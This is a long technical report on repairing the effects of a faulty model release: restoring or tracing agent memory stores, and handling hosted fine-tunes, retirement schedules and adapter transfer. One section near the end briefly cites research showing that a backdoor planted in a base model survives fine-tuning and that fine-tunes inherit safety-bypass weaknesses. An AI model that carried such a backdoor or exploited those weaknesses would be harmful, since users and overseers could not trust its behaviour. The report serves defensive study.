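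Xu and colleagues provide the best evidence for the objection. They stored system rules separately from user preferences and instructed the agents to ignore any preference that conflicts with a rule. The share of trials in which an agent still followed the bad preference then depended heavily on the model and the framework:

| Model | LangChain | LlamaIndex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8.3% | 5.6% |
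| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.9% | 100% |

So some models can disregard a bad entry most of the time if the prompt contains a rule against it and gives that rule priority. Claude's two results show that a provider can't assume every product built on the same weights has the same protection.

No such rule exists for Marta's refund note. Without her full terms, the restored model cannot tell the note from a correct policy. Goyal and Ray found a comparable limit when they swapped the writers and readers of model-written notes. About 80% of the shortfall in accuracy came from information that the writer had omitted or damaged, and 6% came from searching the notes. Rewriting the notes in the new reader's style recovered nothing. Their experiment concerned lost facts rather than false ones, but Marta's note is false because the writer lost the 14-day limit.

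There is also little sign that models reject notes from other models. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents did better with memories written by a different model than with none. GPT-5-mini's memories helped Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek V3.2, and theirs helped GPT-5-mini. Each model gained only slightly more from its own memories. An old version restored by a rollback is likely to use its faulty successor's notes in the same way.

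None of these experiments compares two versions of one model before and after a fault. *Learning on the Job* (2026) has a suitable design. Each model searches a read-only store that another model built, and the researchers compare its results with those it gets without memory. A provider could run the same test by having the restored model search the store from a withdrawn release.

A stronger model can help more by maintaining the memory than by reading it. Jung and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 manage a memory kept in a single text file, and Opus scored 32% on Cascade, 59% on Absence and 80% on Deletion. When it saved a fact, it also recorded what the fact depended on, and when a fact changed, it looked for the affected entries. This cost about 70 times as much as using GPT-4.1 mini, and word-for-word recall fell from 95% to 60%. Opus did not improve results comparably in Mem0 or Graphiti,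 whose formats strip out the wording about dependencies. A provider that brings in such a model only after a fault would therefore find few dependency notes to work with.

The restored model could also go through the store and delete what looks wrong. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a loop that does this for outdated entries. With GLM-4.6 making the decisions, the loop lost every version of 1.3% of the facts, and the answering model got 98.0% of 150 questions right. A smaller model deleted more of the correct facts. Even GLM-4.6 could edit only what its search found. When new messages used a short form of a name, the search often missed the old entry under the full name, and accuracy dropped to 81.3%. The loop also had newer information to compare with the old, whereas Marta's store contains no second note with the right refund terms.

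*Harness the Memory* (2026) reviewed a set of memory benchmarks and found none that tests whether an agent detects and repairs its own earlier errors over many sessions. Until someone measures this, a provider has little basis for relying on the restored model to repair the agent's memory.

### Restoring a store to last Tuesday

A versioned store, such as ChronoMem, can restore the contents it held at an earlier date. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes another system, Kumiho, which keeps every revision of an entry instead of overwriting it. Kumiho moves a tag to the active revision, and ordinary searches skip the others.

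Ines, an invented user, manages a school kitchen with the help of an AI assistant. On Wednesday morning, the provider deploys a version that leaves out exceptions when it summarizes rules. The provider restores the old weights on Friday night and repairs Ines's memory store the following Monday. The simplest repair is to restore the store's contents from Tuesday night. The table compares this with two narrower repairs: deleting every entry the faulty version wrote, and deleting those entries along with everything derived from them.

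| Entry | Day and writer | Correct result | Restore to Tuesday | Delete by writer | Delete by writer and trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Deliveries arrive at 7 a.m." | Monday, old weights | keep | kept | kept | kept |
| "Leo, a new pupil, is allergic to sesame." | Wednesday, Ines | keep | **lost** | kept | kept |
| "We can change orders free of charge." (The contract allows this only up to 48 hours before delivery.) | Wednesday, faulty version | remove | removed | removed | removed |
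| "The food budget is €2,100 a week." | Thursday, faulty version | keep | **lost** | **lost** | **lost** |
| "Change Monday's order on Sunday evening, no fee." | Saturday, restored weights | remove | removed | **still there** | removed |
| "Paul, the cook, is on sick leave." | Monday, old weights; Ines deleted it on Thursday | stay deleted | **comes back** | stays deleted | stays deleted |

The restore removes both false entries, but it also removes the allergy note, which Ines typed into the memory settings herself. If she asks for a lunch menu on Tuesday, the assistant may suggest hummus, which contains sesame. The assistant has also lost any record of orders it placed after the snapshot and might place one again. The information about Paul's health, which Ines had deleted, is back in use.

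To stop deleted entries from returning, the provider must keep a list of deletions and repeat them after every restore. It can also copy user-written entries from the current store into the restored one. Both steps require labels that distinguish Ines's own edits from the assistant's.

Keeping the old versions also takes storage. If a store grows one entry at a time to 1,000 entries of one kilobyte each, and the system saves a full copy at every write, the copies add up to 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 kilobytes, or about 500 megabytes. A log that records only the changes needs about one megabyte. For 100 million such users, the full copies would take 50 petabytes and the logs 100 terabytes, so a large provider would have good reason to store changes and limit how far back they go.

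Old versions also contain text that users may have a right to erase. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that some systems cannot lawfully or safely keep complete records, and suggests shortening retention periods and permanently deleting certain kinds of data. If a provider keeps versions for 30 days and discovers a fault 40 days after it began, it no longer has a clean version to restore.

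### Tags, quarantine and tracing

The narrower repairs depend on what the system recorded when it wrote each entry. For an entry m, let w(m) be its writer and S(m) the set of entries and messages from which the writer produced it. Deletion by writer removes

B₀ = {m : w(m) = θ′}

where θ′ is the faulty version. Tracing continues from there. It adds every entry with at least one source already in the set,

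Bₖ₊₁ = Bₖ ∪ {m : S(m) ∩ Bₖ ≠ ∅}

and stops when a round adds nothing new. For Ines, B₀ contains the notes on orders and the budget, and B₁ also contains Saturday's plan.

Labelling a memory entry with the model version that wrote it is more precise than dating it, because two versions can write to different users' stores on the same day during an A/B test. *MemShift* (2026) proposes labelling each derived entry with the version that wrote it and the versions of its sources. According to the paper, MIF, an existing memory format, can record both but has no rule that invalidates an entry when a source changes. Someone still has to write the software that acts on the label. If an entry wasn't labelled when it was written, the provider can only estimate which version wrote it from dates and deployment logs.

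Quarantine is useful while the provider is working out which entries are bad. The system hides everything from the suspect period without deleting it, then releases entries as people or software check them. Ines's assistant would temporarily forget the allergy, but nobody would have to type it in again. Ding and colleagues suggest a permanent form of quarantine, in which every new entry waits in a separate area until it passes a check. Only 87 of the 435 works in their survey deal with such checks.

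*More Memory, Worse Agents* gives two probabilities that help describe the benefit of quarantine. The first, q, is the probability that the material a model uses to write a new entry includes an affected record. The second, α, is the probability that, when it does, the result is a flagged entry that stays in the store. Each writing step therefore has probability qα of adding such an entry. Hiding all affected records makes q zero, and rejecting every flagged entry makes α zero, so quarantine stops further copies from forming during the investigation. However, a window that closed on Friday would miss the plan the restored model wrote on Saturday.

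*Stashbird* (2026) shows how tracing can spare correct information from deletion. Its system records which conversations support each stored fact. When it deletes a conversation, it also deletes only the facts that no remaining conversation supports. It hides affected summaries from searches until it has written new ones. If Ines had also mentioned her budget in an earlier chat, this method would have kept the entry. It would also keep a false claim supported by two faulty conversations unless the provider removed both.

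*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) treats summaries in a similar way. The system records which messages each summary is based on, so that if one is deleted, it can write a new summary from the rest. Without these records, deleting one message could mean losing the whole summary. The paper also identifies connections that such records don't include. For example, "I live in Paris" and "I usually run next to river Seine" both reveal where someone lives, but neither message was derived from the other.

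A system can log which entries were in the model's prompt when it wrote a new one, but *MemShift* points out that this log only approximates the true dependencies. The model may have ignored much of what it read, in which case using the log to trace corruption deletes too many entries.

### Rebuilding entries from the original messages

After removing the affected entries, a provider can try to recover the correct information they contained. Goyal and Ray tested two ways of repairing notes for a new model. When the model could use only the existing notes, it did not reach 90% of the accuracy it achieved with its own notes in any of 48 histories. When the model went back to the original conversations, Qwen2.5-7B reached this target in 34 of the 48 histories, at a median cost of about $0.76 each. Llama-3.1-8B reached it in none, because every attempt hit the output length limit before finishing.

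Structured data was much easier to repair. Rebuilding records in a fixed schema succeeded in 91 to 96 of 96 cases, depending on the budget, with almost no extra overhead. The schema fitted these artificial histories well, so results would probably be worse for an ordinary user's memory store.

A faulty release complicates the rebuild because the original conversations include the faulty model's replies. If the restored model summarizes all of Wednesday's chat, it may pick up the assistant's claim about free changes. Ines's own messages and the contract she uploaded are safer sources, and the model would recover the budget figure from her Thursday message. She entered the allergy note in the settings and never mentioned it in a chat, so the provider has to copy it from the current store.

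## Customer fine-tunes hosted by OpenAI and Microsoft

A customer can in principle rebuild a fine-tune by training a sound base model on the same examples, just as a provider can rebuild a memory store from old conversations. Whether that is possible depends on the host, the company that trains and runs the fine-tune for the customer. OpenAI and Microsoft both host fine-tunes of OpenAI's models.

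No provider appears to have published a case in which it rolled back customers' fine-tunes because of a fault in the base model. The closest evidence is hosts' schedules for retiring old models, which show which models stop together and which keep running. Unlike a rollback, retirement switches a model off without restoring an earlier version.

### How a host makes and serves a fine-tune

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, describes the procedure. The customer prepares a file of example conversations that contain the answers the model should give. The minimum is ten examples, and OpenAI recommends starting with 50. The customer then uploads the file and starts a training job, naming the file and a base model. In the guide's example, the base is the version of GPT-4.1 nano dated 14 April 2025. The job takes about 15 minutes and produces a model with this identifier:

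ft:gpt-4.1-nano-2025-04-14:openai::BTz2REMH

The parts of the identifier stand for a fine-tune, the dated version of its base model, the organization that trained the fine-tune, an optional label (empty here) and a code for this particular model. The customer's software includes the identifier in every request.

In symbols, a fine-tune is

f = T(θ_b, D)

where θ_b stands for the weights of the dated base b, D for the customer's examples and T for the training procedure. The host runs T once and stores the result. If it later changes the model behind its chat product, then θ_b, D and f all stay the same.

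Microsoft fine-tunes models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), according to its *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. A model's weights are arranged in large matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains an adapter made of two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns). The fine-tuned model uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and r is 16, W contains about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter about 131,000. The adapter can't work without the base weights, so the host must keep them in some form for as long as it serves a fine-tune of them.

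One training job can produce several models. OpenAI and Microsoft both keep checkpoints, which are usable copies of the fine-tune from the last three passes through the training data. Customers can also use a finished fine-tune as the base for another. Microsoft lets customers copy checkpoints to other regions and subscriptions within the same organization, then train and deploy the copies independently. To find every model built on a faulty base, a host would have to trace all of these copies and further fine-tunes.

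Switching off a fine-tune does not delete it. Microsoft distinguishes the model from its deployment, the running service that answers requests. If a deployment receives no requests for 15 days, Microsoft deletes the deployment but keeps the model, which the customer can redeploy at any time.

### Why the GPT-4o rollback did not change fine-tunes

OpenAI used the name GPT-4o for several sets of weights. The sycophantic update of April 2025 changed the version in ChatGPT. A reply in the forum thread *With gpt-4o being deprecated* explains that customers could fine-tune a different version, gpt-4o-2024-08-06. That version predates the update by more than eight months, so neither the update nor the rollback affected its fine-tunes.

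OpenAI's later retirements show how separate these models were. The dates come from OpenAI's *Model release notes*, its *Deprecations* page and a newer copy of that page from 18 November 2026.

| Name | What it ran | OpenAI's end date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | a version that OpenAI kept updating | 13 February 2026 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | ChatGPT's current version, for developers | 17 February 2026 |
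| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and its fine-tunes | one fixed version | 14 January 2027 |

Building a fine-tune on a dated model version protects it from faults in later chat releases, but rolling back the chat product will not fix a fault in the dated version itself.

A faulty release can also affect a fine-tune through its training data. OpenAI's guide recommends distillation, in which a customer collects good answers from a large model and trains a smaller one on them. If a customer had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on answers collected from chatgpt-4o-latest on 26 April 2025, the base would have been unaffected, but the examples could have taught the fine-tune to flatter. The fine-tune's identifier would name only GPT-4.1 mini, so a search for models built on the faulty version would miss it. Marta's enquiry bot has both problems because she trained the faulty release on its own answers.

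Microsoft once replaced a base model on a large scale without changing its fine-tunes. On 31 March 2026, according to its lifecycle policy, it retired two older GPT-4o versions for its Standard deployment type and moved those deployments to GPT-5.1. Fine-tunes of one of those versions, from August 2024, stayed on the old weights, and the policy allows them to run until October 2027. This was a planned upgrade to a newer model, but a rollback would face the same limit, because an adapter trained for one set of weights does not automatically fit another.

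### Retirement dates at the two hosts

OpenAI shuts down fine-tunes together with their base model, while Microsoft keeps them running for about a year longer. The table combines OpenAI's page as of 18 November 2026 with Microsoft's schedule as of 9 June 2026. The OpenAI dates for GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini come from the August copy of its page.

| Base model | OpenAI: base and fine-tunes | Microsoft: base | Microsoft: fine-tunes |
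|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2027 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2026 | 14 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2026 | 14 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 23 October 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 14 October 2027 |
| o4-mini | 23 October 2026 | 16 October 2026 | 16 October 2027 |

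If two customers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same file, one through OpenAI and one through Microsoft, the Microsoft fine-tune would therefore outlast the OpenAI one by 260 days.

Microsoft's dates have changed before. In March 2025, Microsoft still retired fine-tunes on the same schedule as their base models, but it announced longer support at its Build conference that year. In February 2026, a Microsoft employee's post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), gave 31 March 2027 as the end date for fine-tunes of those two models. By June, Microsoft had moved it to October. Individual customers can't get an extension, according to the lifecycle policy, but Microsoft can extend a date for everyone.

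OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity, meaning computers reserved for them.

### If the shared base had a fault

Suppose someone discovers in December 2026 that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o wrongly describes two common medicines as safe to take together. A clinic uses a fine-tune of this version to answer patients' questions, and a shop uses another to sort its email.

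If both hosts keep to the dates above, OpenAI is still serving the base and its fine-tunes. Under OpenAI's usual rule, shutting down the base would also shut down the clinic's bot and the shop's email sorter, even though the fault doesn't affect the sorter. Microsoft has already retired the base, so it has no general service to roll back. But its customers' fine-tunes still run on the faulty weights and could do so for ten more months. Microsoft would have to decide separately what to do about those fine-tunes.

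Neither host could restore an earlier, sound version of the clinic's bot. The bot's saved checkpoints all come from the same base model and would probably share the fault. The clinic could switch to an older fine-tune only if it had trained one on a different base that was still in service. Otherwise, someone would have to fine-tune another base and repeat the testing.

The customer is better off when the base model is sound and the mistake is in its own latest training file. If the clinic still has last month's fine-tune, it can do a true rollback without the host's help by putting that model's identifier back into its software.

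Changing the system message could be a temporary fix, as OpenAI tried with ChatGPT before restoring the old weights. Customers usually write the system messages for their own fine-tunes, so the host would have to ask each customer to make the change. Microsoft also advises customers to keep the system message they used in training, because the model may not perform as expected with a different one. Adding a warning about medicines could therefore make the clinic's bot worse at other tasks.

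Hosts could test each fine-tune and withdraw only those that show the fault. It is unclear how much work this would take because neither company publishes the number of fine-tunes it currently serves. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models since August 2023, but customers may never have used many of these models in a product. In the February 2026 announcement, davevoutila mentions hundreds of customers and trillions of tokens for fine-tunes of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but does not say how many models there were.

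Testing 200,000 models for ten minutes each, for example, would take about 33,000 machine-hours, or one day on 1,400 machines. A large host could probably manage that. Judging the results would be harder, because a host often does not know what a customer's model is supposed to do. An answer that looks wrong for a general assistant may be what the customer trained the model to give.

### The closure of OpenAI's fine-tuning service

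OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in three steps. Existing fine-tunes remain available until OpenAI retires their base.

| Date | Who can no longer start a training job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | organizations that had never run one |
| 2 July 2026 | organizations that had not used a fine-tune in the previous 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | all remaining customers |

OpenAI told developers in an email that its newest models reduce the need for fine-tuning, according to a blog post by Tessl, a software company.

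Once self-serve training closes on 6 January 2027, a customer whose fine-tune is faulty or has been withdrawn by OpenAI cannot train a replacement through that service, even with the original file. Customers who can still train until then gain little, because OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January. A fine-tune of either model that finished training on 5 January would be in service for only nine days.

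The 60-day rule could also end a customer's access to training before January. If OpenAI applies the rule continuously and suspends a customer's only fine-tune for two months, the customer would have no recent use. OpenAI does not explain how it would treat such a case.

OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna, a general model, as the replacement for both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A customer who moves to it without fine-tuning must specify the desired behaviour in the prompt. If Marta's 300 sample answers averaged 150 tokens each, including them all would add 45,000 tokens to every enquiry. She could write a short set of rules instead, but she would need to work out which rules her examples had taught the bot.

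Microsoft allows more retraining, though mainly for existing customers. They can train GPT-4o until at least 1 April 2027 and GPT-4.1 until at least 14 April 2027. For everyone else, training ends when the base model retires. In the February announcement, Microsoft invited new customers to bring their training data, but they had to become GPT-4o fine-tuning customers by 31 March 2026. A customer who turns to Microsoft only after losing a GPT-4o fine-tune at OpenAI would have to choose another base model. In May 2026, Microsoft's options included open-weight models such as Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-20b.

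### Powers to withdraw a model early

Both hosts' policies let them retire a model sooner than scheduled. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. In that case, according to the August copy of its page, it would give as much notice as reasonably possible. OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026, only three months before the shutdown date. It gives no reason on the page for the shorter notice.

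Microsoft usually notifies customers at least 60 days before it retires a generally available model. If it finds security or compliance problems, it can retire a model in an emergency with less notice. Microsoft's policy does not specify whether the emergency retirement of a base model also ends its fine-tunes, which normally have their own retirement schedule. Microsoft states that the weights of a generally available model are fixed and that security patches to the surrounding software do not change the model's answers. It therefore could not repair a fault in the weights under the same version name without breaking that commitment.

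OpenAI's contract with business customers gives it further powers. Under the OpenAI Services Agreement, in the version of 1 May 2025, OpenAI may limit or suspend a customer's access in any of these cases:

- the law requires it
- the customer violates the agreement or OpenAI's policies
- suspension is necessary to prevent or end a "Security Emergency"

OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to notify the customer before a suspension, but it can suspend without notice where reasonably necessary. In a security emergency, it must also try to keep the suspension narrow, which could lead it to suspend the clinic's bot and leave the shop's email sorter running.

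These clauses fit a customer's misuse or an attack better than a fault in the provider's own model. A bot does not break the law merely by giving wrong refund advice, and the error would be hard to call a security emergency. OpenAI could instead use its general right to update its services. If an update materially reduces their functionality, OpenAI must notify the customer, who then has five business days to give 30 days' notice of termination. The clause gives the customer no right to keep the old model.

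The agreement also requires OpenAI to make reasonable efforts to restore access promptly once it verifies that the customer has "resolved the condition requiring suspension". A customer can delete a bad training file or stop a prohibited use, but cannot repair the weights of OpenAI's base model.

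## Experiments on moving a fine-tune to another version of its base model

A host could try to move the fine-tunes of a faulty base model onto the restored version instead of withdrawing them. Researchers have tested such moves mainly to spare developers from retraining whenever a newer base model comes out, so most experiments go from an older version to a newer one, the opposite of a rollback. The host would also need to know whether the fault moves along with the customer's training, which scores on ordinary tasks do not show.

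### What an adapter adds to its base

A LoRA adapter adds the product BA of two thin matrices to an unchanged base matrix W. Its rank r, the number of columns in B, limits it to changing the layer's output in at most r independent directions. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the usual formula with a scaling factor:

W_f = W + (α/r)BA

Here W_f is the fine-tuned matrix, and the developer chooses α to set how strongly the adapter acts.

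Suppose a layer were a single number, 1.0 in the sound base and 1.2 in the faulty release. If 1.5 best fits the customer's examples, training on the faulty base produces an adapter of +0.3.

| Situation | Base | Adapter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on the faulty base | 1.2 | +0.3 | 1.5 |
| Same adapter after the rollback | 1.0 | +0.3 | 1.3 |
| Adapter retrained on the sound base | 1.0 | +0.5 | 1.5 |

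After the rollback, adding the fine-tune's change of 0.3 to the old base's 1.0 gives 1.3, not the customer's 1.5. That result would be right only if the customer had wanted to raise the base by 0.3, whatever its value.

A customer who noticed the fault might have trained an adapter of −0.2 to correct it, which brings the faulty base back to 1.0. On the restored base, the same adapter gives 0.8. For example, if a base tends to leave out exceptions and a customer trains its bot to stress them, the bot could stress them too much once the base is restored.

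Real networks have many layers, which makes the effect of adding an adapter less predictable. If one layer multiplies its input by w₁ and the next multiplies the result by w₂, an adapter that adds 0.3 to w₁ changes the output by 0.3 × w₂ for each unit of input. If the rollback changes w₂ from 2 to 1, it halves the adapter's effect, even though the adapter hasn't changed.

A full fine-tune has no separate base to replace, so rolling back the base leaves the customer's model at its single value of 1.5. Someone with the faulty base's weights could subtract them (1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3) and add the difference to the sound base, but this gives the same 1.3 as the adapter. An adapter's behaviour changes as soon as the host swaps the base, while a full fine-tune changes only if someone rebuilds it.

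### Adding the difference to another version

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this method on whole models in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*. They subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and added the difference to another version of the base, without further training. Their main test used the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1, each available as a pretrained model and as an "Instruct" model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The scores are percentages on tests of school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), advanced science (GPQA) and following instructions (IFEval).

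| Model | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0, pretrained | 55.6 | 17.3 | 22.3 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.0 plus the difference from 3.1 | 82.8 | 44.7 | 25.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1 | 28.8 | 31.5 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1, pretrained | 56.6 | 19.3 | 21.9 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 plus the difference from 3.0 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 32.6 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 31.3 | 80.5 |

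A rollback would require moving fine-tuning from a newer version to an older one, which worked well here. Llama 3.0 with the newer difference added matched or beat Llama 3.0 Instruct on all of these tests except GPQA. But the difference came from the developer's instruction tuning, which is much more extensive than a typical customer's fine-tune.

A test with language data is closer to what a customer might do, although it only moved fine-tunes from an older version to a newer one. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on about 15,000 examples each in Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, then added the resulting weight changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct. The Turkish fine-tune scored 43.2% on both versions, against 27.7% for Llama 3.1 Instruct alone. The Malagasy fine-tune scored 30.8% on the old version and 32.3% on the new one. Llama 3.1 Instruct was slightly better without the Sinhala fine-tune.

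To find out when addition fails, the researchers treated five pretraining checkpoints of another model, OLMo 2 7B, as separate versions and fine-tuned each on the same 220,000 mathematics examples. They then took the weight changes from fine-tuning the newest checkpoint and added them to each earlier one. The table shows the results on GSM8K.

| Earlier checkpoint | Alone | With the newest checkpoint's difference | Fine-tuned directly |
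|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the second training stage | 64.5 | 72.9 | 75.7 |
| End of the first stage | 24.4 | 24.0 | 60.4 |
| Middle of the first stage | 19.4 | 16.0 | 50.7 |
| Early in the first stage | 13.2 | 11.9 | 45.1 |

Addition kept three quarters of the gain from fine-tuning when the target was one step back, but none when it was further back, because the second stage had used different data and changed the model a great deal. Lin and colleagues conclude that addition works best when two versions are "linearly connected", meaning that models on the straight line between their weights also perform well. A provider with both versions could check this before a rollback by testing a model with weights halfway between theirs. Versions separated by a small product update are more likely to pass this test than versions a generation apart.

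Even when adding the difference works poorly, the result can be a useful starting point for customers who still have their training examples. The checkpoint from the end of the first stage scored 24.0% with the newest difference added, and 63.5% after further fine-tuning on the same data. Fine-tuning that checkpoint without the difference gave 60.4%.

### When a copied adapter fails

Tests with adapters are less encouraging than the Llama results for a host that hopes to simply load old adapters onto the restored base. In *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) copied adapters between versions of models with the same architecture, such as from Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B. They also tested Trans-PEFT, their own training method that prepares an adapter for such a move, across seven base models and twelve datasets. The table gives some of their results for LoRA adapters.

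| Update and task | Old base | Copied to new base | Trained with Trans-PEFT, then copied | Retrained on new base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, school mathematics | 81.0% | 40.0% | 84.6% | 84.9% |
| InternLM, school mathematics | 74.4% | 39.5% | 77.6% | 79.6% |
| Qwen, writing code | 62.8% | 75.6% | 79.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen, yes/no questions | 73.1% | 18.1% | 63.3% | 72.6% |

Copying adapters to another version of the base model halved accuracy in mathematics and lowered accuracy on yes/no questions to far below chance, but improved performance on code. A host therefore could not test a few adapters after a rollback, find that they worked, and assume that the rest did too.

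Gu and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing activations, the intermediate values a model computes, in fine-tuned versions of the old and new base models. Activations were similar in the attention layers, which relate words to one another, but differed in the feed-forward layers, which interpretability research associates with stored knowledge. Trans-PEFT therefore makes an adapter rely less on particular feed-forward values by randomly hiding some of them or skipping a feed-forward layer during the customer's original training.

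Customers have to choose this method before they train an adapter, because they cannot apply it to an existing one. Gu and colleagues tested only moves to newer versions. The method might also work in a rollback, because the upper limit they derive on the loss in performance depends on how far the weights moved, not on which version came first.

Individual users may notice more damage than average scores suggest. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) studied adapters that a phone trains on its owner's data, using film tags chosen by 19 people. Copying the adapters from Qwen3-4B to a further-trained version with the same architecture lowered average accuracy from 58.9% to 51.6%. Results got worse for 18 of the 19 users, and 23% of previously correct answers became wrong. Retraining on the users' labelled history restored accuracy to 58.3%.

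Here the old adapter was also a poor starting point for retraining, unlike the difference vectors in the OLMo test. On film tagging, the results were 1.0 point worse than when training started from a generic adapter. The experiments differ in scale and task, so a host would have to test which approach suits its own customers.

Addition can also fail because the same position in two sets of weights need not have the same function. Swapping two units in one layer leaves a network's output unchanged if the next layer's inputs change places to match. For a simple pair of layers, W₁ and W₂, this means replacing them with

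W₁′ = PW₁ and W₂′ = W₂Pᵀ

where P is a matrix that reorders the units (any constants added in the first layer must be reordered too). Two base models trained from different starting points may therefore have similar units in different places. An adapter meant to strengthen a unit that responds to refund terms could strengthen one that responds to dates.

In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) find the reordering of units that best aligns the old base with the new one, apply it to the difference vector and add the result to the new base. In attention layers, their method matches whole heads (groups of units that work in parallel) before the units inside them, so that units from separate heads do not mix. It needs the weights of both bases and the fine-tune, but no training or examples. The researchers report that it improved the new versions'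 performance on the fine-tunes' tasks, for both images and text. Reordering may add little in an ordinary rollback, because most units have probably kept their places if the provider made the faulty release by training the earlier one further.

### Training a new adapter on the old one's answers

Heirloom, a system by Chen and colleagues, transfers a fine-tune using the old personalized model's predictions instead of its weights. It records those predictions, unloads the old model, and trains a new adapter on the new base to reproduce them. This is a form of distillation, with the old model as "teacher" and the new one as "student". For film tags, the system records the teacher's probability for each of 15 tags, so the student learns from all the probabilities and not just the teacher's top choice.

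Heirloom came within 0.8 points of the old accuracy on the Qwen3-4B update, using up to 128 stored film descriptions per user and none of the users' own tags. It also worked when the new base had a different architecture or vocabulary. Across three such upgrades, the average change in accuracy ranged from −0.3 to +1.9 points, while the generic adapter for the new base was 12.1 to 15.4 points less accurate than the old personal model. One migration took 38 minutes on a phone and used 20% of its battery.

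Heirloom's weakness in a rollback is that its teacher runs on the faulty base. Chen and colleagues found that Heirloom tends to keep the old model's wrong answers along with its right ones, whereas retraining on users' labels corrects more of the mistakes. If the fault caused a wrong answer, the student would learn it too. To prevent this, a host would have to identify the affected questions and leave them out of the transfer.

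The methods place different demands on whoever carries out the move:

| Method | What it needs at the time of the rollback | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Load the old adapter (LoRA) | the adapter and a base with the same architecture | large losses on some tasks |
| Add the difference (Lin and colleagues) | weights of the fine-tune and both bases | fails when the versions are far apart |
| Trans-PEFT (Gu and colleagues) | an adapter trained with this method in advance | does not help existing adapters |
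| Reorder, then add (Rinaldi and colleagues) | weights of the fine-tune and both bases | meant for bases with the same architecture |
| Heirloom (Chen and colleagues) | a working copy of the old fine-tune, and sample inputs | also copies wrong answers |
| Retrain | the customer's examples and a training service | repeats errors in the examples |

Customers who fine-tune through OpenAI have neither the base weights nor the fine-tuned ones, so they cannot themselves use the methods that add weight differences. They can train on model outputs or their own examples instead, if a training service is still open to them.

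### Does a base model's fault reach its fine-tunes?

Fine-tuning usually leaves much of a base model's behaviour in place. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this with cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, using three random seeds, and measured 32 biases. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. Fully fine-tuned versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B supported the result.

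Fine-tuning can also bring out a tendency that is barely visible in the base model. Itzhak and colleagues measured how far prior beliefs influence a model's judgement of a valid argument, on a scale from −1 to 1. T5 scored −0.03 before fine-tuning on its original instruction data and 0.50 afterwards, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. They suggest that pretraining creates latent biases, which later training reveals or modifies. If so, a host that tests only the base model could miss a fault that appears in some of its customers' models.

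Security research also suggests that faults in a base model persist through fine-tuning. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses that let users get around safety training. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a fault planted in a base model still took effect about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. The fine-tuned model did that task almost as well as one built on a base model without the fault.

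These experiments show that faults in a base model can reach its fine-tunes, but repairing the base does not always repair the fine-tune. A full fine-tune has its own copy of the inherited weights, so repairing the base does not change it. With an adapter on a shared base, a rollback removes the faulty base weights, but the result may still be wrong if the adapter had learned to compensate for the fault or if the customer's examples contained it. The transfer experiments measured task accuracy, so a good score does not show that a known fault would disappear.

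The Llama scores hint at which faults would move with an adapter. On MATH, the old base with the newer fine-tuning scored 44.7%, close to the 50.3% of Llama 3.1 Instruct. The new base with the older fine-tuning scored 29.9%, close to the 28.8% of Llama 3.0 Instruct. The skill mostly moved with the fine-tuning that had taught it. If faults behave the same way, moving an adapter to the restored version would bring along faults from the customer's own training file but leave behind those the provider had introduced into the base.

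The clinic's base model wrongly called two medicines safe to combine. Putting the clinic's adapter on the restored base would probably remove the error if the adapter was trained only on examples about booking appointments. But if the training data included examples about those medicines written by the faulty model, the adapter might repeat the error on any base.

### Traits passed on through a model's answers

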